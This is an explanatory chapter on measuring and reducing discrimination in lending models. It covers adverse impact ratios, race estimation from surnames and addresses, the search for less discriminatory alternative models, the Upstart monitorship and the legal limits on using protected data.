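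Practical significance is a judgment about whether a gap is large enough to matter. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) is the law firm's final report on its monitoring of Upstart, an online consumer lender, under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm looked for alternative models only when a disparity was both statistically and practically significant. The gap in approvals between Black and white applicants met both tests. Black, Hispanic and female borrowers also paid somewhat higher rates, but those gaps fell below the firm's practical threshold, so it did not pursue them.

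Relman Colfax says that, in its experience, it is not unusual for a credit model to have a significant disparity for at least one protected group. If lenders treated every such disparity as proof of discrimination, they would have to reject many models, but if they ignored the disparities, they would never look for a better model.

### Where the 80% threshold comes from

Many analysts take an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The threshold comes from hiring. The Uniform Guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treated a group's hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. RiskTemplate's *Disparate Impact Testing Techniques* (2026), a compliance guide for lenders, lists the "four-fifths rule" among the methods that regulators and plaintiffs have used.

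No lending statute contains this threshold. CRA says that financial regulators have set no threshold, and that some practitioners look more closely at ratios below 0.8 while others use 0.9. Some also flag standardized mean differences above 0.3, a cutoff that also has no official basis. Kumar and colleagues note that the standardized mean difference has some precedent in credit, whereas the 80% rule comes from employment cases. The hypothetical lender would fail all these tests. If it used the rent records described earlier, it would approve 85% of A and 70% of B, a ratio of 0.82, which passes at 0.8 and fails at 0.9. Neither result would establish whether it had complied with the law.

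The threshold is also a poor fit for mortgages, because lenders approve most applicants. Suppose a lender approved 95% of one group and 76% of another. The ratio would be 0.8, but the lender would refuse the second group almost five times as often (24% against 5%). An employer that hires 5% of one group and 4% of another has the same ratio, but it rejects both groups at almost the same rate (95% and 96%). A mortgage lender should therefore report both approval and refusal rates, because the adverse impact ratio alone can make a large difference in refusals look small.

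### Which controls are legitimate

The right controls depend on what the measurement is for. Kumar and colleagues report that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants, and that federal agencies have preferred tests that control for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax used no such controls when it measured approval gaps for its second report on Upstart (2021). These approaches are compatible because Relman Colfax was deciding whether to look for a better model and drew no legal conclusion from the gap.

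If someone accuses the hypothetical lender's staff of treating similar applicants differently, controlling for the risk band is reasonable, and the result of zero supports the lender. But if the complaint is about the model or the cut-off, the same control is a mistake, because it removes the effect of the disputed practice. A model that applies one formula to everyone will always have a marginal effect of zero once the analyst controls for every variable in the formula, even if some of them have nothing to do with repayment.

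Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show by example how a control can hide a gap. A town has a high-income neighborhood with 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and a low-income one with 30 from group a and 70 from group b. The lender approves everyone in the first neighborhood and nobody in the second. Approval rates are equal within each neighborhood, so a test that controls for neighborhood finds no disparity, even though the lender approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b across the town. If the lender's rule were to refuse anyone from the second neighborhood, this control would completely hide redlining.

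Controls can also hide discrimination from earlier in the process. Suppose credit-report errors put 100 people from each group in the 20% band, and underwriters correct the errors for 80 people in A and 20 in B. The lender then approves everyone whose record was corrected and rejects the rest. An analyst who controls for the credit record after corrections will find no difference between the groups. Controlling for the record at the time of application would reveal a gap of 60 percentage points, with 80% of A approved and 20% of B.

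Leaving out a sound control causes the opposite error. An outsider who uses public HMDA data can't control for credit scores, and might mistake a difference in credit history for unequal treatment. The lender can control for them because it has the full application file. The safest controls are facts that bear on repayment, that the lender's staff could not influence, and that are not themselves the subject of the complaint.

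Some control variables are disputed. The loan-to-value ratio predicts losses, but it also depends on how much a family has saved or inherited. Controlling for it is appropriate when testing whether underwriters apply the rules evenly, but much less so when testing whether the lender's down-payment rule shuts out one group. No statistical procedure can determine which question the lender should ask.

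### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Most lenders outside the mortgage market estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method:

1. Clean up the surname and look it up in a census list of 151,671 names, which covers about 90% of the population. The list gives the share of people with each name in six racial and ethnic groups.
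2. Locate the address on a map, if possible within a census block group, which is a small neighborhood.
3. For each racial group, find the share of its national population that lives in that area.
4. Multiply the surname share by the area share for each group, then divide each product by the sum of all six.

As a formula, for race r, surname s and area g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

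The CFPB works through the case of someone named Smith in California, using the whole state as the area to keep the example simple.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
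| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

Living in California lowers the chance that this person is Black from 22% to 17%, because relatively few Black Americans live there. This assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in an area whatever their surname. The calculation would be wrong if, for example, Black people named Jones favored a particular neighborhood.

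The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which people had reported their race. It had first dropped 12% of the original sample, mostly because the surname was not on the list. The AUC is the chance that the method gives a random member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

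An AUC of 0.95 for Black applicants doesn't mean that the method can label individuals reliably. Some analysts count people as members of a group only if their estimated probability of belonging to it is at least 80%. By the CFPB's figures, that rule would correctly identify 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants, or 39%, and would wrongly label another 580 people as Black. The CFPB uses the probabilities directly.

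### How these estimates bias the measured gap

Errors in race estimates tend to be related to income, and therefore to approval, which makes them more harmful than random errors. In the town that Chen and colleagues describe, an analyst who guessed race from neighborhood would label everyone in the rich area as a and everyone in the poor area as b, and would measure a gap of 100 points when the true gap is 40.

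The researchers found the same kind of exaggeration in about 17 million real mortgage applications when they estimated race from location alone. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in neighborhoods where their group was a large majority than elsewhere. A threshold rule mostly counts applicants from those majority neighborhoods, so it understated both groups' overall approval rates. At a 90% threshold, the rule also discarded the 63% of applicants to whom it could not assign a race.

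Weighting avoids the threshold by counting each applicant partly toward every group. Someone with a 17% chance of being Black adds 0.17 to the count of Black applicants. This method usually understates gaps between groups. In the extreme case, names and addresses would reveal nothing about group membership, and each of the hypothetical lender's applicants would have a 50% chance of being in either group. The weighted approval rate would then be 65% for both, and the 30-point gap would disappear. In the real mortgage data, weighting understated the gaps that the threshold rule exaggerated.

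In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) tested several methods on 54,248 home-purchase applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The public records contain race but no names, so the researchers assigned each applicant a surname drawn from the census distribution for their race. The true adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.869. All the usual methods, including the threshold rule, gave estimates closer to 1. The weighted method was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, enough to hide nearly all of the disparity.

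A regression method cut the error to 2.2 points. It relates approval to the race probabilities and calculates the expected approval rate for people whose probability is 100%. The researchers also adjusted the census figures for income because mortgage applicants differ from the general population. Hispanic people make up 45% of the area's residents but 17% of the applicants in the sample.

The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The regression assumes that names and addresses are related to approval only through race, and the researchers generated the surnames to satisfy that assumption. Real addresses are also related to house prices and local jobs. In a separate simulation, the regression was less accurate than the simpler methods when location had a strong enough effect. McCartan and colleagues developed a related correction, which reduced error by up to 84% when they estimated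 racial differences in party registration from North Carolina voter records. That is encouraging, but loan approvals are a different setting.

Chen et al. and Fisher et al. disagree about whether the threshold rule overstates or understates disparities. The rule's bias depends on the data and the race estimates, which differ between the two studies, so a lender can't apply a standard correction to an old BISG result. Weighting understates disparities more consistently than the threshold rule does, so lenders should be especially careful when weighting shows little disparity.

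### Why mortgage lenders need BISG less

Mortgage lenders already have the race and sex that applicants report, so they can calculate most of these measures directly. Fisher and colleagues found that the threshold, weighting and regression methods all gave identical answers when used with true labels. Lenders have less need for BISG here, but they can still use it to estimate the race of applicants who decline to report it. Dropping those applicants may give a misleading result if they differ from those who respond. Lenders may also want to use BISG to estimate whom their advertising reached before anyone applied.

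Other lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race so that the lenders can test their own compliance, but few do. Black and colleagues argue that the availability of BISG gives lenders a reason not to collect better data. Regulators have accepted BISG estimates, while collecting applicants' own answers creates legal duties and could produce evidence for a lawsuit.

### Small samples, overlapping groups and missing data

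Self-reported data don't help much when a group is small. Only 108 of the 54,248 Los Angeles applicants were in the American Indian and Alaska Native category. Fisher and colleagues considered this too few for an accurate approval rate, so they merged the category with multiracial applicants and others. If lenders had approved 80% of the 108, the margin of error would have been about 7.5 percentage points. The data covered nearly the whole metropolitan market, and a single lender would have far fewer applications.

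Pooling several years or a wider area can enlarge a small sample, provided the lender's rules did not change in between. Merging groups also enlarges the sample but may combine people whose experiences have little in common. Where neither works, the lender should report the margin of error. A gap that is not statistically significant in a small sample may still be large.

Samad and colleagues warn that testing one characteristic at a time can also miss disparities affecting people who belong to two protected groups. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from four groups and approves 60% of Black women, 80% of Black men, 78% of white women and 80% of white men. The adverse impact ratio is 0.89 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, and 0.86 for women compared with men. Both ratios pass the 80% test, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.75,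 which fails.

Testing every combination of demographic groups makes each sample smaller and produces more false alarms. One engineer told Black and colleagues that fair-lending staff work with a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, which has 14 cells. If a lender made 14 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 51% chance of finding at least one significant gap even if no real gaps existed. The lender can reduce this risk by using a stricter significance level or by checking whether a gap reappears in the next year's applications. Both require more data, and the smallest groups are the least likely to have enough.

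For some protected characteristics, lenders have no data to test. HMDA records include age, race, ethnicity and sex, but not religion, disability or whether an applicant has children, all of which the Fair Housing Act covers. A specialist told Black and colleagues that disability data were "much, much more difficult" to collect, and no equivalent of BISG exists for disability. A mortgage lender could compare applicants who report disability benefits as income with those who don't. This would miss many disabled people who live on wages, but it might reveal a rule that handles benefit income badly. Without some such check, a lender can't tell whether its model has a disparate impact on disabled applicants.

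## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a large gap can look for a less discriminatory alternative. One often exists, because there is usually more than one good way to predict who will repay. Black and colleagues found that lenders search for alternatives in widely varying ways.

### Why equally accurate models differ

Suppose a lender has 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and 40 in each group would repay. Two models each refuse everyone who would default, but also wrongly refuse ten applicants who would repay, so both classify 90 of the 100 applicants correctly. The first model wrongly refuses two applicants from group A and eight from group B, so it approves 38 from A and 32 from B. The second wrongly refuses five from each group, so it approves 35 from each.

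Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Training finds a model that fits past loans well, but it doesn't favor models with less disparity. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude that there is almost always a model with less disparity that is equally accurate, within a margin the developer has to choose. They are more cautious about how much less disparity is possible, because an accurate model has few errors left to redistribute.

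The number of alternatives also depends on the type of model. Fitting a logistic regression twice to the same loans and variables produces the same scorecard. Training a random forest involves random choices, such as which loans each tree learns from, so changing the random seed, the number that starts those choices, can produce a different model. Larger samples shrink the differences between versions. A big lender that uses a scorecard may therefore have fewer alternatives than academic research suggests, since most of that research uses small public datasets.

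### A cash-flow variable in the running example

The hypothetical lender puts 200 people from group A and 500 from group B in a band with an average risk of 20%. Suppose it adds a variable from bank statements, the account balance at the end of each month, and this splits the band into people with a 5% risk and people with a 30% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 2% default risk | 800 | 500 |
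| At 5% default risk | 80 | 200 |
| At 30% default risk | 120 | 300 |
| Approved by the old model | 800 | 500 |
| Approved by the new model, with a 10% cut-off | 880 | 700 |

The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.625 to 0.795 (70% ÷ 88%). The gap among repayers falls from 28 points to 15, and the AUC rises from 0.77 to 0.82. No applicant loses an approval, and the lender makes 280 more loans. It expects 14 more defaults, which raises the default rate among its borrowers from 2% to 2.5%. The lender still gains, because the added loans have a 5% default risk, well below its 10% cut-off.

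Few alternatives are this easy to accept, because the new variable adds information the old model lacked. Most search methods rearrange information the lender already has.

### Dropping and replacing variables

In the simplest search, the developer starts with the finished model, removes one variable, refits the model, records the change in accuracy and disparity, then restores the variable and repeats with the next. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes adding or dropping variables as the only option with traditional statistical models. Its example is a bank that replaces one credit score with a less disparate variable.

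Replacing or redefining a variable can preserve information that deleting it would lose. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) repeats an example from 1994 federal guidance, in which gross income understates what many elderly applicants can afford because some of their income is untaxed. A lender can fix this by giving untaxed income more weight.

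Upstart, the online consumer lender, went further with its education variables. According to Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored it, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It then split colleges into two sets, those where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group and all others, and adjusted the incomes so that both sets had the same average. A college whose graduates earned 10% more than the average for its set counted as 10% above average overall. The adjustment kept education in the model but used the racial makeup of colleges, which would be riskier under the 2026 commentary to Regulation B.

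A developer who removes variables one at a time from a 30-variable model tests only 30 of more than a billion possible combinations. The method also fails when variables overlap. If income and savings carry much of the same information about race, removing either one may leave the gap almost unchanged, because the refitted model gives more weight to the other. Removing a variable can even increase a disparity. If the hypothetical lender started with the cash-flow variable and dropped it, the adverse impact ratio would fall from 0.795 back to 0.625.

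### Searching across settings and random seeds

A boosted-tree model has settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the number of trees and the maximum number of questions in each tree. In a broader search, analysts train models with many combinations of settings and variables, discard those that predict too poorly, and choose the one with the least disparity from the rest. Relman Colfax's team used this method on Upstart's model, with optimization software to find promising combinations.

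Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested an even simpler search, which changes only the random seed or the sample of training records. They drew 100 models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured it on data they had set aside. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. "Usefulness" is the share of good cases a model accepts minus a weighted share of the bad cases it accepts. The Adult data come from a census, and the models predict who earns more than $50,000.

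| Data and model | What changed between versions | Change in gap | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Adult, logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
| Adult, random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |
| German credit, all models | Either | −1.4 to +0.2 points | None significant |

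The random forest became both slightly fairer and slightly more useful, so a trade-off isn't inevitable. But on the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, none of the changes in the gap was statistically significant.

The main danger in this kind of search is choosing a model that did well by chance. If a developer tested 100 models that would each approve 50% of a group in the long run, using a different sample of 200 people from the group for each, the best would show an approval rate of about 59% by chance alone. The developer therefore needs to check the chosen model on a fresh sample. In tests by Laufer and colleagues, the chosen model was also the least disparate on fresh data 73% of the time for decision trees on the Adult data, but only 30% to 37% of the time for random forests. On the German data, the chosen model was the least disparate less than 2% of the time, close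 to the rate for picking one of 100 models at random.

### Deciding when to stop

A developer can always train one more model, so the search needs a stopping rule. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers one. The lender first sets a threshold, the smallest expected improvement worth paying for, by comparing the cost of training another model with the value it places on reducing the gap between groups. After each new model, the algorithm multiplies two upper limits, one on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far and one on how much better it could be. For example, if the smallest gap so far is 10 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10, and if the chance of any improvement is at most 2%, the expected gain is at most 0.2 points. The lender stops when this product falls below the threshold,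 and can show the calculation to a court or an examiner.

The researchers tested the rule on Adult, employment and HMDA data, with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points between the most and least disparate models, while accuracy varied by less than five. After about 60 models, training another one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases ten models were enough. The rule usually stopped the search tens of models later than necessary. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

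Those figures are too favorable to apply to most mortgage lenders. Each model was trained on part of a sample of 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the hundreds of thousands or millions of records typical in credit. Random forests on the HMDA data were an exception, because choosing the one with the least disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

The guarantee applies only to the training process the lender chose. A lender could retrain a stable scorecard 100 times, show that retraining it again would be pointless, and never try the cash-flow variable. A court would need to ask why the lender chose that process.

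### Comparing model families

Samad and colleagues propose comparing different types of model before adjusting any one of them. They call this a "horizontal" search and recommend it to organizations that lack the staff or computing power for a long search within one type. Using the 2021 HMDA data, they compared five types on several fairness measures, including the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between how often a model is right about qualified white applicants and how often it is right about qualified Black applicants.

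The gap was 5% for a nearest-neighbors model, which predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past applicants, and 6% for logistic regression. It was 11% for a decision tree, 14% for naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent of one another, and 24% for a random forest. The random forest also had the highest median accuracy, just above 67%.

These differences are large, but they don't establish that any of the five models is a less discriminatory alternative. The models predict lenders' past decisions, not repayment, so a fairer model might just be worse at reproducing old refusals. The models also differ in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't hold performance constant. A lender with its own repayment records could run the same comparison properly in a few days, which would be a sensible first step.

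The researchers also trained each model with and without race. Adding race hardly changed the accuracy of logistic regression, nearest neighbors or naive Bayes. It often lowered the refusal rate for Black applicants, most clearly for the tree-based models and naive Bayes. A lender could not use those versions, because they take race as an input.

### Fairness penalties and adversarial training

The methods so far train models for accuracy and then choose among them. A developer can instead build the disparity into training, by having the algorithm minimize

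prediction error + λ × disparity

where λ is the penalty for each unit of disparity. With λ at zero, the algorithm considers only accuracy. Suppose one model has an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.30, and another has an error of 0.31 and a gap of 0.18. The algorithm prefers the second once λ exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.08. Nothing in the data determines the right value of λ, so the lender has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024) describes an equivalent approach for boosted trees, in which the developer optimizes one goal and sets a limit on the other.

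Distribution matching penalizes a model for differences between the groups' whole distributions of scores. The National Fair Housing Alliance and FairPlay, a company that sells fairness software, tried it on mortgage models. Samad and colleagues, several of whom work for the alliance, report that it cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. A 13% cut would matter to the people approved because of it, but it would only reduce the hypothetical lender's 30-point gap to about 26 points.

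Adversarial debiasing trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions. Training rewards the first model for predicting default and penalizes it when the adversary succeeds. Upstart moved to this method after trying to remove variables, according to its own account, *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. It told its monitor, Relman Colfax, that the method was efficient and effective, but Relman Colfax did not check the details. Upstart planned to use the method to reduce disparate impact only when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. Relman Colfax recommended a threshold of 0.90.

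A penalty can narrow the measured gap between groups without changing who is approved. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, but most training algorithms require measures that change smoothly, so developers substitute something like the gap in average scores. If a penalty lowered the estimated risk of group B's refused applicants from 30% to 25%, the average gap would shrink but the lender would still refuse all of them. Gillis and colleagues warn that a search using such substitutes can make an achievable improvement look impossible.

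A penalty can also make predictions less accurate. The algorithm might give positive weight to a variable that is unrelated to repayment but common in group B, or ignore a useful one that is rare there. Some applicants would then get loans they can't afford, and others would be denied loans they could have repaid. Reviewers should therefore check which variables gained or lost weight and which applicants gained or lost approval, as well as the two summary numbers.

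Other methods adjust a finished model's output. The most direct is to set a more lenient cut-off for one group, for example by approving applicants in group A with an estimated risk of up to 10% and applicants in group B with up to 25%. This needs no retraining and can produce almost any approval ratio, but it is plainly disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same estimated risk could get different decisions based on their group.

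### An exhaustive search with integer programming

Gillis and colleagues designed a search that can also show that no better model of a certain kind exists. It covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted variables and approve anyone whose total is high enough, much as a scorecard does. The search solves this problem:

minimize the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused

subject to:

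- share of good borrowers refused ≤ the current model's share + ε₁
- share of defaulters approved ≤ the current model's share + ε₂

The two ε values are small allowances, normally zero. For each applicant in the data, the program adds a variable that equals 1 if the model misclassifies that person and 0 otherwise. Because these variables must be whole numbers, the method is called integer programming. A solver rules out ranges of weights that can't beat the best model found so far, and continues until nothing is left to examine or time runs out. It then reports the best model found and the lowest gap still possible. If the model's gap equals that lowest possible gap, the lender knows that no linear model does better on those data.

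The researchers ran 18 searches on three datasets: 10,459 records on home-equity credit lines from FICO, the 1,000 German loans and 32,561 census records. They used 60% of each dataset to train an ordinary model, 20% for the search and 20% for a final test. Some searches simulated a lender that had tightened its standards or moved into a market with a different repayment rate. The solver found a less disparate model every time and proved that 14 of the 18 models were the best possible, often within minutes.

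The FICO data gave the clearest improvement. The groups compared were people with thin and thick credit files. File thickness is not a protected characteristic, but it often affects protected groups. For a logistic regression, the search cut the gap in wrongful refusals from 13.9 points to 3.3, and from 10.2 points to 2.3 on the final test data. The reduction in disparity held up on the test data in 15 of the 18 searches.

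The limits on business performance held up less well on the test data. In all 12 searches on the FICO and German data, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters there than the original model did. The increase was only one percentage point in the FICO example above (12.6% against 11.6%), but in the corresponding German search the share rose from 34.4% to 62.3%. A lender would not accept that German model as equivalent. An exact result on a small sample may not hold on other data, so a plaintiff who presents one in court should expect the lender to test it on other data.

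The two limits can also exclude alternatives that a lender would want. The cash-flow model lowers the share of good borrowers the hypothetical lender refuses from 31% to 16%. Because it approves more people, it also raises the share of defaulters approved from 16% to 24%, so it would exceed the second limit even though the extra loans are profitable. The lender could raise ε₂, but someone would have to justify the new value.

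A negative result is also narrow, because it rules out only linear models with these variables and this definition of default. A boosted tree or a new data source might still do better. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest lender could choose a measure of disparity under which the search finds no alternatives. They also say that after a successful search, the lender should have its developers build a better model rather than simply adopt the one the solver returns.

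### What Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas proved

Lenders sometimes defend a disparity by saying that any reduction must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues proved when that is true for a fixed set of people. If groups repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model has to approve them at different rates. Below a certain level of usefulness, however, some set of decisions always exists that is at least as useful and has no gap at all. When a lender gives equal weight to the share of good borrowers it approves and the share of defaulters it approves, and good borrowers greatly outnumber defaulters, that level is:

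1 − (applicants in the group that repays more often ÷ all repayers) × difference in repayment rates

For the hypothetical lender this comes to 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,834) × (94.4% − 89.0%), or 0.97. The lender approves 69.5% of good borrowers and 15.7% of defaulters, so its actual figure is the difference, 0.54, which is far below the point where the trade-off becomes unavoidable.

This proof shows that a less discriminatory alternative could exist, but it doesn't give the lender one. The proof allows decisions based on knowing who will repay, and no real model has that information. In the example, no rule using only the two original risk bands can reach equal approval rates with the same usefulness, because the lender can't tell people within a band apart. The lender needs better data, such as the cash-flow variable.

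Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the single least discriminatory model is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But a reasonably fast method can get close to the minimum, say within 1% of it, if the lender knows each type of applicant's true chance of repaying. They infer that computational difficulty is a weak excuse as long as the law ignores trivial improvements.

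They also proved that a plaintiff can nearly always produce a model that looks better on past data. For example, given one set of applicants whose repayment is known and another who applied later, a rule could approve only the applicants in the first set who repaid and everyone in the second. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for assessing new applicants. They conclude that a court can't rely on measured performance alone and must ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new people. On that question, a simple model deserves more trust than a complex one with slightly better measured performance.

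Two models that look identical before launch may turn out to have different gaps. If a year of records shows that the model a lender rejected would have had the smaller gap, the lender has good reason to switch, but this is poor evidence that it did anything wrong. A careful search often passes over models that turn out better on later data, so Laufer and colleagues advise against penalizing lenders for having considered and rejected them. Such penalties would make it safer for lenders not to search at all.

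### The Upstart dispute over lost accuracy

The fullest public record of a real search comes from Upstart, which makes consumer loans rather than conventional mortgages. In December 2020, it agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to let Relman Colfax test its model. The monitors found no good evidence that individual variables were close proxies for race or sex, but they found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the approval gap for Black applicants. Upstart had already updated its model by the time they finished, so they recommended a method for future searches.

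The monitors also would not recommend a model that created a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for some group. Upstart accepted these conditions and most of the monitors' other advice, but the two sides could not agree on how much less accurate an alternative model could be.

The monitors estimated a likely range for the current model's performance, which they called the Uncertainty Interval, and treated any alternative that performed within that range as good enough. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. In an invented example, the current model has an AUC of 0.780, with a likely range of 0.772 to 0.788, and the alternative has an AUC of 0.775. The monitors would accept the alternative because 0.775 is within the range. But both models are tested on the same borrowers,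 so a sample that is hard to predict lowers both results, and the difference between them is much more certain than either result alone. That difference might be 0.005, with a likely range of 0.003 to 0.007. Upstart could then say with confidence that the alternative is worse.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference is real. The monitors replied, correctly, that a real difference can still be too small to matter in practice, but their interval doesn't measure that very well. It narrows as the sample grows, so a large lender would have to tolerate a smaller loss than a small lender with the same business. The monitors also forecast the effects on the business directly and called the results mixed. The alternative model would have benefited Upstart directly, but it would also have affected the banks and investors that fund the loans, and their reaction could have hurt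 Upstart. When the monitors compared only how well the two models predicted default, leaving out early repayment, the models were essentially indistinguishable.

Upstart argued that it is unlike a bank because its investors pay for accurate predictions. In the joint announcement that ended the monitorship, Upstart said that the monitors' alternative would unacceptably compromise accuracy and offered its own, which the monitors did not validate.

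Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart and require an alternative model to match the original's measured performance. It warned that lenders would then adopt alternatives "rarely if ever", since developers have already tuned the original to do as well as possible on the chosen measure. This is a strong argument against requiring equal performance, at least for searches that use the same data. It is weaker when the lender adds new information, as in the cash-flow example, where accuracy improves.

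### Whether training with protected data is disparate treatment

All these searches use data on applicants' race or sex at some point, and the legal risk depends on where. A lender that retrains a model 100 times without demographic data and then compares the results by race uses race only to choose among the finished models. A lender that trains a model with a fairness penalty uses the race of past borrowers to set the model's weights. In both cases, the finished model doesn't require a new applicant's race, unlike a model that has race as an input or a different cut-off for each group.

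Those who argue that penalties are lawful point out that two applicants with the same file get the same score whatever their race, so the lender has not treated them differently. *Inclusive Communities* also allows some awareness of race in designing neutral solutions. If the law lets a plaintiff demand a model with smaller disparities, it would be odd to forbid the lender from using the data needed to find one.

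Opponents argue that if a model counts savings less heavily only because doing so raises approvals for Black applicants, race explains the decision even though the formula doesn't include it. An applicant with large savings who was denied as a result could say that the lender changed the rules because of race. The word "advantaging" in the 2026 commentary to Regulation B strengthens this argument.

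Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A model still in development resembles a test that nobody has taken. Replacing a model already in use because of its racial results is closer to what New Haven did, although the lender would not be reversing past decisions.

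Gillis and colleagues observe that lending cases rarely reach the question of alternatives, so courts have had few chances to apply any of this to credit models. Race-blind retraining followed by a comparison seems fairly easy to defend, especially when the chosen model is just as accurate. Penalties and adversarial training are more open to legal challenge, particularly when the lender gives up accuracy and some applicants lose approvals. The cash-flow variable is the easiest to defend because the lender would want it even if nobody had measured the disparity.

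### Whether lenders have a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that lenders should have to make a reasonable effort to find a less discriminatory model before they use one with a disparate impact. An applicant who sues rarely has the data, money or expertise to build an alternative, while the lender's developers already compare many versions for accuracy and could compare disparities at the same time. They also argue that a lender can hardly call a model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact.

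Older employment law gives some support for requiring lenders to search for a less discriminatory model. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that a company defending a practice had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose with less racial impact. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines told employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test. But in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) the Supreme Court described alternatives as something for the worker to prove, and later cases mostly followed that approach. HUD's rule for housing also puts this burden on the plaintiff.

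Critics object that the duty to search has no natural limit. Richard Pace, a consultant quoted by Hays and colleagues, complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". The stopping rule partly addresses this objection by giving lenders a defensible point to end one kind of search, but it doesn't determine how many kinds to try or how much a smaller gap is worth. Agencies have not settled those questions either. In 2020 HUD said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it said that some added cost would not by itself rule an alternative out.

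Even before 2026, the critics had the stronger legal argument. Regulators, including the CFPB, had urged lenders to search, and many did so to satisfy examiners, but neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act states a duty to search. While it stands, the CFPB's new rule removes the basis for such a duty under ECOA. Under the Fair Housing Act, a mortgage lender can still lose if a plaintiff proves that a suitable alternative exists, whether or not the lender looked for one. To prove that, the plaintiff would normally need a court order for the lender's model and loan records.

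## Setting cut-offs and prices: the policy choices a model cannot make

A credit model only estimates risk, however much a lender improves it. Before an estimated 20% chance of default can lead to a refusal, someone must decide how much a repaid loan is worth and how much a default costs.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the hypothetical lender makes loans of $100,000. It gains $4,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $40,000 on each default, the same 40% loss rate as before. If p is the risk of default, the expected profit on a loan is:

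(1 − p) × $4,000 − p × $40,000

This equals zero when p is 4,000 ÷ 44,000, or 9.1%. A loan in the 2% band earns $3,120 on average, while a loan in the 20% band loses $4,800. A lender that wants the most profit therefore refuses everyone in the 20% band.

Now suppose a government agency guarantees part of each loan, so that a default costs the lender only $12,000. The break-even risk rises to 4,000 ÷ 16,000, or 25%. Loans in the 20% band now earn $800 each, and the lender approves all 2,000 applicants. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.625 to 1, although the model and its estimates have not changed.

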